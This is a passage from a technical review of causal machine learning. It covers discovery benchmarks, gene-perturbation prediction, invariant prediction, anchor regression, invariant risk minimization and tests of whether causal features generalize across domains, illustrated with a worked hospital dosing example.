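Two of the real data sets came from machines built for such tests. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes the machines, a computer-controlled wind tunnel and light tunnel. The wind tunnel has fans, a hatch and barometers, and the light tunnel has a colored light source, two rotating polarizers, light sensors and a camera. An experimenter can set 21 of the wind tunnel's 32 variables and 32 of the light tunnel's 41. The physics is well understood, and randomized experiments confirmed the causal graphs.

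Older discovery methods had mixed results on these rigs. Two found the strong, roughly linear effects of the light source on the sensors but had trouble detecting the nonlinear effects of the polarizers and the effects of weak extra lamps. A third, designed for time series, did about as well as random guessing on the wind tunnel, even though the data matched the setting it was intended for.

### When the variables themselves are hidden

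Discovery methods take a table whose columns are already the right variables. Causal representation learning tries to recover the variables as well. It assumes that a few unseen causal variables, linked by a structural causal model, produce the raw data through a "mixing function", much as the positions of objects produce an image. The task is to undo the mixing and find the graph. (Some researchers use the name for a different aim. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, look for features that predict reliably across environments, which is invariant prediction.)

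Without further assumptions the task is impossible, because many sets of variables could have produced the same images. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, set out a theorem by Buchholz and colleagues (2023) that makes it possible under these conditions:

1. The hidden variables follow a linear structural causal model with normal noise.
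2. The mixing function can be nonlinear, but different hidden values must always give different observations, and in the basic version it adds no noise.
3. Besides ordinary data, there is a data set for each hidden variable in which an intervention changed that variable alone.

The hidden variables and their graph are then identifiable, apart from the order and scale of the variables. The third condition is demanding because someone must be able to intervene separately on every variable before anyone knows what the variables are.

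Gamella and colleagues tested the accompanying method on the light tunnel. The hidden variables were the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarizers. A computer drew their values from a linear model with normally distributed noise. The method received only the camera's pictures, 10,000 without intervention and 10,000 for each of five interventions. On pictures from a noise-free simulator, the recovered variables had a mean correlation of 0.89 with the true ones. On the real pictures, the mean correlation was 0.29, and five runs from different random starting points produced very different graphs.

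The pictures contained enough information to recover all five settings, since an ordinary network trained with the right answers could do so. The method probably failed because it assumes noise-free mixing, while the pictures were affected by camera noise and flicker in the lamp. Two other methods, which rely on different kinds of data, also failed. One could not separate the polarizer angles even when its input included readings from a sensor that measured one of them almost perfectly. Because a computer set the hidden variables, the experiment tested only the assumptions about mixing. In a natural system, the assumptions about the causal model could fail too.

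### Learning by acting

A learner that can act may not need a causal graph. A reinforcement learning system that explores by choosing actions at random is running an experiment. In the hospital, this would mean assigning doses by lottery, which reveals the drug's effect even if nobody records severity. However, some patients would receive doses that earlier results suggest are bad, and the experiment would provide evidence only about the doses tried. Extending the result to a much larger dose requires an assumption, such as that the outcome changes linearly with dose.

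To avoid that drawback, many systems learn from logs of someone else's decisions. Bareinboim and colleagues call this off-policy learning, as distinct from online learning. Most standard methods assume that the logged variables include everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. If the hospital's log omits severity, a system trained on it will estimate that the dose has no effect. A common correction is to reweight the cases by how often doctors chose each dose, but this cannot fix the error because the log does not include the reason for their choice.

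Logs can still be a useful start. Bareinboim and colleagues describe procedures that learn what they can from confounded logs and then run experiments to learn the rest. They also study learners that consider the decision-maker's intended action before choosing one. In the dose example, a doctor's intended dose i is a clue to severity, so the expected recovery under an imposed dose t is t − i. Here the best dose is the same whatever the doctor intended, since every patient gains equally from the drug. If sicker patients benefited more, the doctor's intended dose would help the learner decide whom to treat.

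### Thousands of interventions on genes

Biologists can run far more interventions on cells than hospitals can on patients. With the gene-editing technique CRISPR, they can switch off, weaken or boost a chosen gene, which is close to a do() operation, and then measure the activity ("expression") of thousands of genes in each cell.

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) used these experiments to test discovery methods. The benchmark covers about 163,000 cells from each of two human cell lines, with 622 perturbed genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1. Nobody knows the true graph, so predicted arrows were checked against biological databases and against held-out cells, where perturbing a real cause should change its supposed effect. Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that ignored them, and methods based on causal theory did no better than others. This contradicts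 the pattern in simulations, including TabCausal's. Many methods could not scale to so many genes, and real cells have feedback loops, which most causal graphs exclude. According to *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, empirical methods later developed for the benchmark outperformed the theory-based ones.

Other methods predict the result of a perturbation directly, without learning a graph. Several groups trained large networks, called foundation models, on the expression profiles of millions of cells, hoping the networks would learn enough biology to predict the results of experiments nobody had done. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five of these models and two other deep models with very simple prediction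 rules.

The first test used data from experiments that boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single perturbations and half of the pairs, then predicted expression for the other 62 pairs. This was repeated over five random splits. Every deep model had a substantially larger error than a simple rule, the additive baseline, which adds the two single-gene changes on a logarithmic scale and uses no data on pairs. The rule is hard to beat because most combinations are close to additive. Of 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, only 5,035, or 4%, showed a detectable interaction. But the deep models were no better at finding those interactions than a rule that predicts no change, and they rarely predicted correctly that two genes would reinforce each other.

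The second test concerned single genes that were absent from the training perturbations. Here the rivals were the average profile over all the training perturbations and a linear model,

Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b,

where Y holds the expression of every measured gene under every perturbation, G describes each measured gene by ten numbers, P describes each perturbation by ten numbers, b is the average profile and W is a small matrix fitted to the data. For a new perturbation, the model takes the ten numbers of the gene that it targets. No deep model consistently beat either rival.

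The same linear model, with a P learned from perturbations in another cell line, predicted best overall. Descriptions of genes learned from millions of unperturbed cells gave only a small benefit. This fits the causal hierarchy theorem, which gives no reason to expect observation alone to reveal the effects of interventions. But this is only one comparison, and the networks might have failed for other reasons. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four data sets, though they did ask the developers of the models to check their code.

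### The dispute over scoring

Several groups replied that the scores were at fault. Many perturbations barely change a cell, so predicting no change is often nearly right, as *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* points out. Perturbed cells may also share a general reaction, such as stress. A rule that predicts only this reaction can correlate well with the measurements while giving the same answer whichever gene is perturbed. Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber, who are critics of deep learning, accept part of this. In slides for a 2025 workshop at EMBL, a European molecular biology laboratory, they state that such systematic differences inflate a popular correlation score. The problem also affects training. *Diversity by Design* (2025) attributes models' tendency to predict the average to a training error dominated by genes that hardly respond, and improves the models by giving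 more weight to genes that do.

The fullest reply came from Miller and colleagues in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*. They used 14 data sets to test whether each of 13 scores could distinguish a deliberately good prediction from an uninformative one. Common scores such as mean squared error often failed this test. On the scores that passed, deep models beat the average, no-change and linear rules, and sometimes the additive rule.

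This is a serious correction, but it does not make the earlier result wrong. A drug developer who wants to know which genes respond needs a different score from one who needs the size of the response. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* gives the most useful explanation of the disagreement. Across nine data sets, simple rules nearly solved about 40% of the cases and left about 30% largely unexplained. Averaging over all cases hides the deep models' advantage in the unexplained ones. There, they were better than the rules at predicting which genes would respond and in which direction, but not at predicting the size of the response.

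### New genes, new pairs and new cell types

By late 2026, the best results came from predicting the effects of new perturbations in cells where researchers had already tested others. MapPFN, a model by Sextro, Kłos and Dernbach (2026), comes closest to the textbook idea of learning a causal model from experiments. They first trained it on simulated gene networks. For each network, it received data on unperturbed cells and the results of several knockouts (perturbations that disable a gene), and had to predict the result of another. For real cells, it uses the results of knockouts already performed in them as context. They then trained it further on real data and tested it on 50 genes in melanoma and leukemia cells. The scores below measure how well each method identified the genes that respond, and a perfect score is 1.

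| Method | Melanoma | Leukemia |
|---|---|---|
| MapPFN, simulated and real training | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| MapPFN, simulated training only | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Best other deep model | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| Linear model | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| No change | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Real cells with the same knockout | 0.82 | 0.86 |

On melanoma, the simulation-trained network scored 0.34, while the same network trained only on real data scored 0.09, so the simulated interventions accounted for most of the score. Removing the real knockouts from the simulation-trained network's context lowered its score to 0.25. Both results are good evidence that the model's performance came from interventional data. On leukemia, however, the model was barely better than predicting no change. Sextro and colleagues attribute this to the data set, in which, unlike in the simulated networks, only 23 of the genes were targets and the rest were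 downstream markers.

Other results also vary with the data. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports that on one large gene-perturbation collection, a simple linear model beat every deep variant, and the predictions of GEARS, a well-known deep model, correlated at only 0.08 with the measured changes. In *PerturbDiff* (2026), a linear model was competitive on a huge drug data set but did no better than chance at telling gene perturbations apart. For pairs of genes, the additive rule is still hard to beat. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026), the score of a model based on causal representation learning differed from that of the additive rule by less than 2%.

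Predicting the effects of perturbations in new cell types is harder. Li, You and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*, tested 13 methods on 25 data sets with 24 scores, and no method generalized consistently to new cell types. For new perturbations in a cell line in its training data, the model in *OCCAM* (2026) predicted changes that had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured ones, compared with 0.23 for copying the effect of the same perturbation from other cell lines. In a new line of stem cells measured with a different technique, it was better than simple rules at telling perturbations apart. But all five deep models in that test had errors in expression level more than ten times as large as those of a rule that predicts no change.

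Choosing an intervention, as when a biologist looks for a drug target, also means working backwards from a desired change to the gene that would produce it. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which three models built for forward prediction, including GEARS, were close to chance at identifying which perturbation had caused an observed change in an unfamiliar cell line.

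## Predictors that stay valid when the environment changes

The developer's task is to predict recovery at hospitals outside the training data, not to choose a dose. Suppose many hospitals record severity, dose and the lab reading but not recovery, so the developer's software has to fill in the missing recovery values. The lab reading is then a legitimate input, even though it comes after recovery, and the developer has to decide whether to use it.

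No predictor works in every conceivable environment. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, calls the general problem unsolvable without assumptions, because old data don't help if the new data are unrelated to them. Researchers working on invariant prediction assume that part of the relation between the outcome and the other variables is the same in every environment, and they try to find that part.

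### Invariant sets of features

An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital. A set of features is invariant if the distribution of Y given those features is the same in every environment. The distribution of the features themselves may differ between environments. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) defines invariance this way for a pair of distributions.

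Suppose the second hospital, where doctors ignore severity (T = U_T), also has a laboratory instrument that reads d units too high, so S = Y + d + U_S. The table gives the best prediction of recovery from each of several sets of features.

| Features used | First hospital | Second hospital | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, with variance 3 | 0, with variance 6 | No |
| T | 0 | T | No |
| C | −C | −2C | No |
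| S | 0.75S | 0.86(S − d) | No |
| T and C | T − 2C | T − 2C | Yes |
| T, C and S | (T − 2C + S)/2 | (T − 2C + S − d)/2 | Only if d = 0 |

(The lab reading combined with only one of the two causes is not invariant either.)

Some researchers use a weaker definition that requires only the mean of Y given the features to stay the same. If recovery were more variable at the second hospital, so that U_Y had variance 4, then T − 2C would still be the best prediction from the two causes, but its average squared error would be 4 instead of 1. The set {T, C} would be invariant under the weaker definition but not under the stricter one.

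Another family of methods looks for features whose distribution is the same across environments. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that this can impose the wrong kind of invariance. For example, the distribution of severity is different in a hospital with sicker patients, but severity can still be a useful predictor there.

### Why the parents of the outcome qualify

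Dose and severity, the parents of recovery, passed the test in the table. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) proved in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that, under certain conditions, a variable's parents pass this test in general. The argument has three premises.

1. The mechanisms are autonomous: changing one equation leaves the others as they were.
2. The environments differ only in the equations of variables other than Y.
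3. No hidden variable confounds Y with its parents, so the noise in Y is independent of the parents in every environment.

The distribution of Y given its parents depends only on Y's equation and its noise. Both are the same across environments, so this distribution is too. A patient with dose t and severity c has a recovery of t − 2c + U_Y, whether or not the doctor based the dose on severity.

Premise 1 fails if the change in prescribing also changes the effect of a prescribed dose. Suppose patients at the second hospital distrust the uniform doses and skip half their tablets. Each prescribed unit then adds only half a unit of recovery, and the error of T − 2C rises from 1 to 1.25.

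Premise 2 fails if a hospital uses a stronger version of the drug, so that Y = aT − 2C + U_Y with a = 2. If doctors prescribe as they did at the first hospital, the error of T − 2C is now 3. The rule that includes the lab reading, (T − 2C + S)/2, has an error of 1, because the reading reflects some of the extra recovery.

*An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) gives a method that predicts better in linear models of this kind. In the dose example, the developer would regress the lab reading on dose and severity at the new hospital, which requires no recovery data. The result is aT − 2C, so the coefficient on dose is the drug's new strength. The best prediction of recovery is half of this fitted value plus half of the lab reading itself. Those two weights are the same whatever a is, so the developer can learn them from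 earlier hospitals, and the error is back to 0.5. The method works here even though the relation between recovery and its causes has changed. It requires Y to have at least one effect among the features, and the equation for that effect must not change.

Premise 3 fails if severity is missing from the records. The dose is then the only recorded parent, and the slope of recovery on dose is 0 at the first hospital and 1 at the second, so {T} is not invariant. A hidden cause is harmless if it affects only recovery and has the same distribution everywhere, because it becomes part of the noise. But when a hidden confounder's distribution shifts, the true causal coefficients can predict worse than an ordinary regression.

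### Causal and anticausal tasks

Chaibub Neto calls a prediction task causal if the features influence the outcome and anticausal if the outcome influences the features, a distinction he takes from a 2012 paper by Schölkopf and others. Predicting recovery from dose and severity is a causal task, while predicting it from the lab reading is an anticausal one.

In a causal task with no hidden confounding, the distribution of Y given the features is a mechanism, so it can stay the same when the distribution of the features changes. In an anticausal task, the mechanism is instead the distribution of the features given Y. Suppose the developer has only the lab reading, and the instrument is equally accurate at both hospitals (d = 0). The equation S = Y + U_S is the same at both, but the best prediction is 0.75S at the first hospital and 0.86S at the second. Recovery varies more at the second hospital,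 so an unusual reading there is more likely to reflect an unusual recovery than a measurement error. The developer could correct the rule after learning how recovery is distributed at the new hospital, but the uncorrected rule is not invariant.

It can be hard to tell whether a task is causal or anticausal. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss handwritten digits in a dialogue between two fictional students. On one view, the task is anticausal, because the digit the writer had in mind caused the pixels. On the other view, the pixels caused the label, because a person chose it by looking at the image. If the second view is right, ordinary training should transfer well in most tasks where people label the data. This would not apply to predicting a tumor biopsy result from an X-ray, because the X-ray did not cause the result.

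In a purely anticausal task, Y has no parents among the features, so the developer cannot apply the argument from parents. Chaibub Neto designed a method for this case. He shows that removing the confounders' influence from both the training and test data can make the predictions more stable, and that removing it from the training data alone is not enough.

### When the causes predict worse

Requiring a predictor to be stable can make it less accurate in a given environment. At the first hospital, the stable predictor T − 2C has an average squared error of 1, the variance of U_Y. The lab reading S is a second, equally accurate source of information about recovery, and the best rule that includes it, (T − 2C + S)/2, has an error of 0.5.

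Now suppose that the reading is d units too high at a new hospital and nobody knows it. The rule adds half of the reading, so each prediction is d/2 too high, and the error becomes

1/2 + d²/4.

The error of T − 2C is still 1. The two errors are equal when d² = 2, so using only the causes is better when |d| is greater than √2, or about 1.4. The measurement noise in the reading has a standard deviation of 1, so the instrument would have to be off by more than its usual random error before using it made the predictions worse. The change in prescribing habits doesn't matter here because it affects neither rule.

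The developer could also give the reading a smaller weight. With weight w on S and 1 − w on T − 2C, the error is

(1 − w)² + w²(1 + d²).

The best weight for the reading is w = 1/(2 + d²), which gives an error of (1 + d²)/(2 + d²). At d² = 2, the weight is 1/4 and the error is 0.75, compared with 1 for each of the other two rules.

This calculation applies when a developer has some idea of how large the shift might be but does not know its direction. A developer who knew the instrument read exactly d units too high would subtract d and bring the error back to 0.5.

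### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turned this compromise into a general method for linear prediction. It uses an "anchor", a variable that nothing else in the system influences and that accounts for differences in the training data. An anchor could be a label for the hospital, the time period or the experimental batch. The method chooses the coefficients b that minimize

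E[(part of the prediction error not explained by the anchor)²] + γ × E[(part explained by the anchor)²],

where the prediction error is Y − Xᵀb and "explained" means predicted by a linear regression on the anchor. If the anchor is a hospital label, the second part is the average prediction error at each hospital. The number γ, which the analyst chooses, sets the penalty for rules that are systematically too high at some hospitals and too low at others.

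In the dose example, suppose that the training data come equally from two hospitals, and the instrument reads one unit too high at one and one unit too low at the other. For a rule with weight w on the reading, the objective is

(1 − w)² + w² + γw²,

which is smallest at w = 1/(2 + γ). This is the same formula as before, with γ in place of d². The match illustrates the main theorem of Rothenhäusler and colleagues, according to which the objective equals the worst average squared error over a certain set of shifts. The shifts have to be in directions in which the anchor moved the training data, and γ limits their size. Here they are all the shifts of the lab reading up to √γ in either direction.

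The table shows the error of four such rules at a new hospital.

| Shift in lab reading | γ = 0 (weight 1/2) | γ = 1 (weight 1/3) | γ = 2 (weight 1/4) | Very large γ (weight near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 1 |
| √2 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.19 | 1 |

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares on the pooled data, so this method gives the best protection against shifts as large as those in the training data. As γ grows, the rule approaches T − 2C.

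Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with a hidden confounder H, where X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise. The anchor A is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and both noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, and least squares gives about 1.67. If a new environment sets A to 1.8, the mean squared error is 5 with the causal coefficient, 4.67 with least squares, and 4.24 with an intermediate coefficient of 1.38. The causal coefficient is best only for protection against arbitrarily large shifts in X, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues consider rare in practice.

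The method also works if the anchor affects Y or a hidden variable directly, although a large γ then no longer leads to the causal coefficients. But the guarantee covers only shifts in directions in which the training environments already differed. If the instrument was equally accurate at every training hospital, no value of γ protects against a faulty instrument. Choosing γ also amounts to predicting how large future shifts will be, which can't be done from the training data.

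### Invariant causal prediction

Anchor regression does not say which variables are causes. Peters and colleagues had earlier used invariance for that purpose, reasoning that if the parents of Y form an invariant set, the sets that fail a test of invariance can be ruled out. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), has these steps:

1. For every subset of the features, test whether the relation between Y and that subset is the same in all environments. In the linear version, this means the same regression coefficients and the same distribution of prediction errors. Each test has a chance of at most α, such as 5%, of rejecting a set that really is invariant.
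2. Keep all the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Report only the features that belong to every one of these subsets.
4. For each coefficient, combine the confidence intervals from all the remaining subsets into one wide interval.

If the parents are an invariant set, then with probability at least 1 − α, all the reported features are true parents. The output contains only features common to all the subsets that are not rejected, so it can include a feature that is not a parent only if the set of parents is rejected, which happens with probability at most α. The analyst therefore doesn't have to correct for the number of tests. The combined intervals cover the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α.

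What ICP finds depends on how the environments differ. Suppose there is plenty of data from two hospitals.

| What differs between the hospitals | Subsets that remain | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing and the instrument | {T, C} | T and C |
| Prescribing only | {T, C} and {T, C, S} | T and C |
| The instrument only | all four subsets without S, including the empty one | nothing |

In the last case the data rule out the lab reading as a parent of recovery but do not identify the parents. An empty output never violates the guarantee, so the guarantee puts no lower limit on how often the method will find anything. The middle case shows that ICP is aimed more at finding causes than at prediction, since ICP leaves out the lab reading even though it is reliable at both hospitals and would halve the error.

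Peters and colleagues give conditions under which ICP finds all the parents of Y in a linear model with Gaussian noise. One condition is that each variable except Y has its own intervention. In some graphs, intervening on a single well-placed parent is enough.

In simulations with 100 different settings, ICP kept its rate of false selections at or below the guaranteed 5%, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. However, LiNGAM was the best method for finding the exact set of parents in 54 settings, while ICP was the best in 23.

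Peters and colleagues also tested ICP on yeast, using the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 normal samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They held back the data from the strain lacking the suspected cause and used it to check the result. ICP returned eight pairs of cause and effect that they could check, and six were correct, compared with about 9% for random guessing. The other methods each got one or two of their top eight pairs right. The result is impressive but rests on very few pairs, and the success rate depends on the settings. When they loosened the requirement that the model fit the data well, ICP returned 21 pairs, of which nine were correct.

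If the premises fail, ICP will often reject every subset and report nothing, so it makes no false claim. Peters and colleagues also show that, under some further assumptions, ICP at worst reports an indirect cause of Y as a direct cause when the premises fail, and does not report an effect of Y as a direct cause.

The original ICP tests assume a continuous outcome. *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues, 2023) extends ICP to yes-or-no outcomes, counts and survival times. It too includes an example in which adding an effect of Y as a predictor makes predictions more accurate but unstable across environments.

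The number of subsets is a more basic limit, since thirty features have more than a billion. Analysts therefore have to narrow the list of features first, as Peters and colleagues did by preselecting ten candidate genes for each target. The method also needs features that could plausibly cause the target, and a single pixel in a photograph doesn't cause anything a developer wants to predict.

### Invariant risk minimization

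In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method for such data, invariant risk minimization (IRM). Their motivating example was a classifier trained on photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. It learns to recognize the landscape and fails on a cow at the beach. If the share of cows in pastures is 80% in one country and 90% in another, the difference suggests that the background is unreliable. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data and so discards this difference.

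IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which computes features from the raw input, and a final step w, which turns the features into a prediction. It minimizes the total error over the training environments, subject to the constraint that the same w is the best possible final step for Φ in every training environment. For squared error, this means the mean of Y given the features is the same in every training environment.

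Solving this problem exactly is very difficult, because checking the constraint means training a new final step in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty. It multiplies the predictor's output by a dummy number k and minimizes

Σ_e { R_e(Φ) + λ × [slope of R_e(k × Φ) with respect to k, at k = 1]² },

where Φ is now the whole predictor, R_e is its average error in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the error in some environment would fall when all the predictions were scaled slightly up or down, the slope is not zero and the predictor pays a penalty.

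In the dose example, suppose the lab reading is correct at one training hospital and two units too high at the other. Pooled training without an intercept gives the reading a weight of 1/4, with an average error of 0.75. Scaling the predictions up would reduce the error at the first hospital, and scaling them down would reduce it at the second, so the penalty is positive at both. The penalty is zero at both hospitals for T − 2C, so the weight on the reading shrinks to zero as λ grows.

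The best-known test was Colored MNIST, an artificial task built from images of handwritten digits. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but Arjovsky and colleagues flipped a random 25% of the labels. A model that identified every digit correctly and ignored everything else would therefore predict the label correctly 75% of the time. They colored each image red or green so that the color matched the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

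| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

ERM mostly learned to rely on color and did far worse than guessing when the relation between color and label reversed. IRM's accuracy came fairly close to that of a network that never saw the colors. IRM succeeded, but on a task designed to have exactly one unreliable feature and two training environments that expose it.

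### How invariant risk minimization fails

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, for linear representations, a predictor that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant in new ones if the training environments are numerous and different enough. The number of environments needed grows with the number of inputs. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, although two environments were enough in their Colored MNIST test.

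The dose example shows why the number of environments matters. Suppose two lab readings, S₁ and S₂, each equal recovery plus independent noise with variance 1. Both instruments are correctly calibrated at the first hospital, but at the second, S₁ is one unit too high and S₂ is two units too high. Neither reading is reliable on its own, but the shifts cancel in the combination 2S₁ − S₂, which equals recovery plus noise with variance 5 at both hospitals. Together with dose and severity, this combination forms an invariant set of features and reduces the error from 1 to 0.83, so a method that looks for the most accurate invariant rule will use it. At a third hospital, where S₁ is three units too high and S₂ is correct, the error of that rule is 1.83. Data from a third training hospital with a different pattern of shifts would have shown that the cancellation was a coincidence, but the developer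 needs more hospitals when there are more unreliable features.

Rosenfeld and others found in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) that the method often fails to recover the right predictor, even in linear problems. With nonlinear models, it can fail badly when the test data are too different from the training data, which is the situation it was meant for.

Another problem with IRMv1 is that its penalty can be zero for a predictor that is not invariant. This happens in the single lab reading example if the reading is one unit too high at one training hospital and one unit too low at the other. Pooled training gives the reading a weight of 1/3, so the predictions are too high by 1/3 at one hospital and too low by 1/3 at the other, and the rule is not invariant. But multiplying all the predictions by a number close to 1 would not reduce the error at either hospital, so the penalty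 is exactly zero. IRMv1 therefore returns the same rule as ERM for every λ, even though the original constraint would have ruled it out.

Kamath and others studied this gap between the principle and the penalty in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). They also tested IRMv1 on variants of Colored MNIST, including some where color was the reliable feature and digit shape was not. IRMv1 failed most clearly on those. A method that detects invariance should succeed whichever feature is reliable, so this result casts doubt on whether IRMv1's success on the original Colored MNIST showed that it detects invariance.

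Another test with colored digits was even less favorable to IRM. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports running the published IRM code on a data set with two possible colors for each label. One version had four training environments, and another had two with the color proportions reversed. IRM did no better than ERM in either version, even though a network given only gray images solved the task.

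These results are evidence against one objective and its approximation more than against the idea of invariance. The example with two readings raises a more basic problem for that idea, because its rule is invariant across all the training data and still fails elsewhere.

### Why an invariant set need not be causal

The parents of Y are invariant under the three premises, but other sets can be too. If the instrument is equally accurate at every hospital, then {T, C, S} is also invariant, even though the lab reading is an effect of recovery. This set is better for the developer because its error is 0.5 instead of 1. Even the empty set is invariant if the distribution of recovery never changes, but it is of little use for prediction.

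Kostin and colleagues give a similar example about skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms as possible features. One symptom looks different in populations with different skin tones, so a rule that relies on it may not transfer. If the other symptom presents the same way in every population, adding it to the two causes gives a larger invariant set and more accurate predictions.

This is consistent with the statement by Arjovsky and colleagues that an invariant predictor uses only the direct causes of Y. Their statement covers every environment that interventions on the other variables could produce, including one where somebody overwrites the lab reading with an arbitrary number. The hospitals that will use the developer's software are a much smaller set of environments. Invariance across them implies causation only if they vary enough to break every non-causal relation.

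The developer therefore needs to know which mechanisms will change, and the causal graph doesn't contain that information. Kostin and colleagues suggest listing the sets of variables that might be invariant, training a predictor on each, and using a small sample of labeled cases from the new environment to choose among them. In the dose example, the candidates would be {T, C} and {T, C, S}, and the developer would need recovery data for some patients at the new hospital.

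For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues show that the number of labeled cases needed to choose between the candidates is roughly inversely proportional to the difference between their errors in the new environment, and they prove that no method can do fundamentally better. If the instrument is accurate, the errors are 0.5 and 1, and a small sample is enough. If the reading is off by 1.4 units, close to the break-even point, the errors are 0.99 and 1. The developer would then need on the order of a hundred patients or more to tell which rule is better, although the choice hardly matters when the errors are so close. Causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large, because the wrong candidate then makes much larger errors and a few labeled cases are enough to identify it.

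## Whether causal features improve prediction on real data

The dose example satisfies the premises of invariant prediction by design. Nobody can guarantee that real hospitals, schools or states do, so researchers have tested whether predictors based on causal ideas make fewer errors in environments outside the training data.

### Ordinary training as a rival

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for prediction in new environments, often tested on different data and under different rules. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, including ERM and IRM, using a common set of tests called DomainBed. The tests used seven collections of images, each divided into domains. In one collection, the domains include photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained each algorithm on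 all the domains but one and tested it on the one left out. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each algorithm and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

The table gives accuracy in the unseen domain, in percent, for three ways of choosing an algorithm's settings.

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM, all seven | IRM, all seven | Best specialized method, all seven | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
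|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| One training domain left out at a time | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No specialized method beat ERM's average by more than one point. ERM also beat the best published results on the four collections where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made that comparison. They credit ERM's results to a larger network, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning, and note that other methods might gain from the same changes.

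The last two columns show how much the results depend on tuning. IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST was almost 12 points when its settings were chosen using data from the test domain, but it vanished when they were chosen using data from the training domains. A network that uses color is more accurate in the training domains, so tuning there tends to favor a weak invariance penalty. Similarly, in the dose example, a developer who chose anchor regression's γ by the error at the training hospitals would, with enough data, choose γ = 1, which is ordinary least squares. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider a method incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

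### Sixteen tasks with named features

DomainBed tested algorithms on images, not sets of causal features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used tables of data whose columns have names such as age, education and smoking. Their 16 tasks include predicting income, unemployment, voting, diabetes and death in hospital. For each task, they consulted published research, government sources and a doctor, and sorted the features as follows:

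- Causal: the feature almost certainly affects the outcome, and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature.
- Arguably causal: all the causal features, plus those that affect the outcome but may also be affected by it, and those that plausibly affect it.
- Anticausal: the outcome almost certainly affects the feature, and the reverse is hard to argue.

The diabetes task has 25 features, and its domains are racial groups. The four features counted as causal were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The 17 arguably causal features also included obesity, diet and exercise, which were not counted as causal because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. Six features were anticausal, including high blood pressure, heart disease and health insurance.

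Nastl and Hardt trained standard models, such as neural networks and combinations of decision trees, on each set of features. They chose settings by accuracy in the training domain, then measured accuracy in both that domain and the new one. The main results come from about 42,000 models.

On all 16 tasks, up to error bars, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both domains, and models with the arguably causal features beat those with the smaller causal set. The abstract uses the words "without exception", but some of the differences are too small to be certain. The size of the advantage varied a lot. For diabetes, every set of features gave an accuracy of between about 82% and 84% in the new domain, and so did always predicting the more common answer. For income, the results ranged over about 20 percentage points.

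The causal features did not make up for their lower accuracy with greater stability. The drop in accuracy from the training domain to the new one was significantly smaller with all the features on seven tasks. It was significantly smaller with the causal features on only one, hospital mortality, where the causal model predicted the most common outcome. Causal models did much the same on seven of the 16 tasks, so they often had little accuracy to lose. On 15 tasks, the drop with the arguably causal features was indistinguishable from the drop with all the features.

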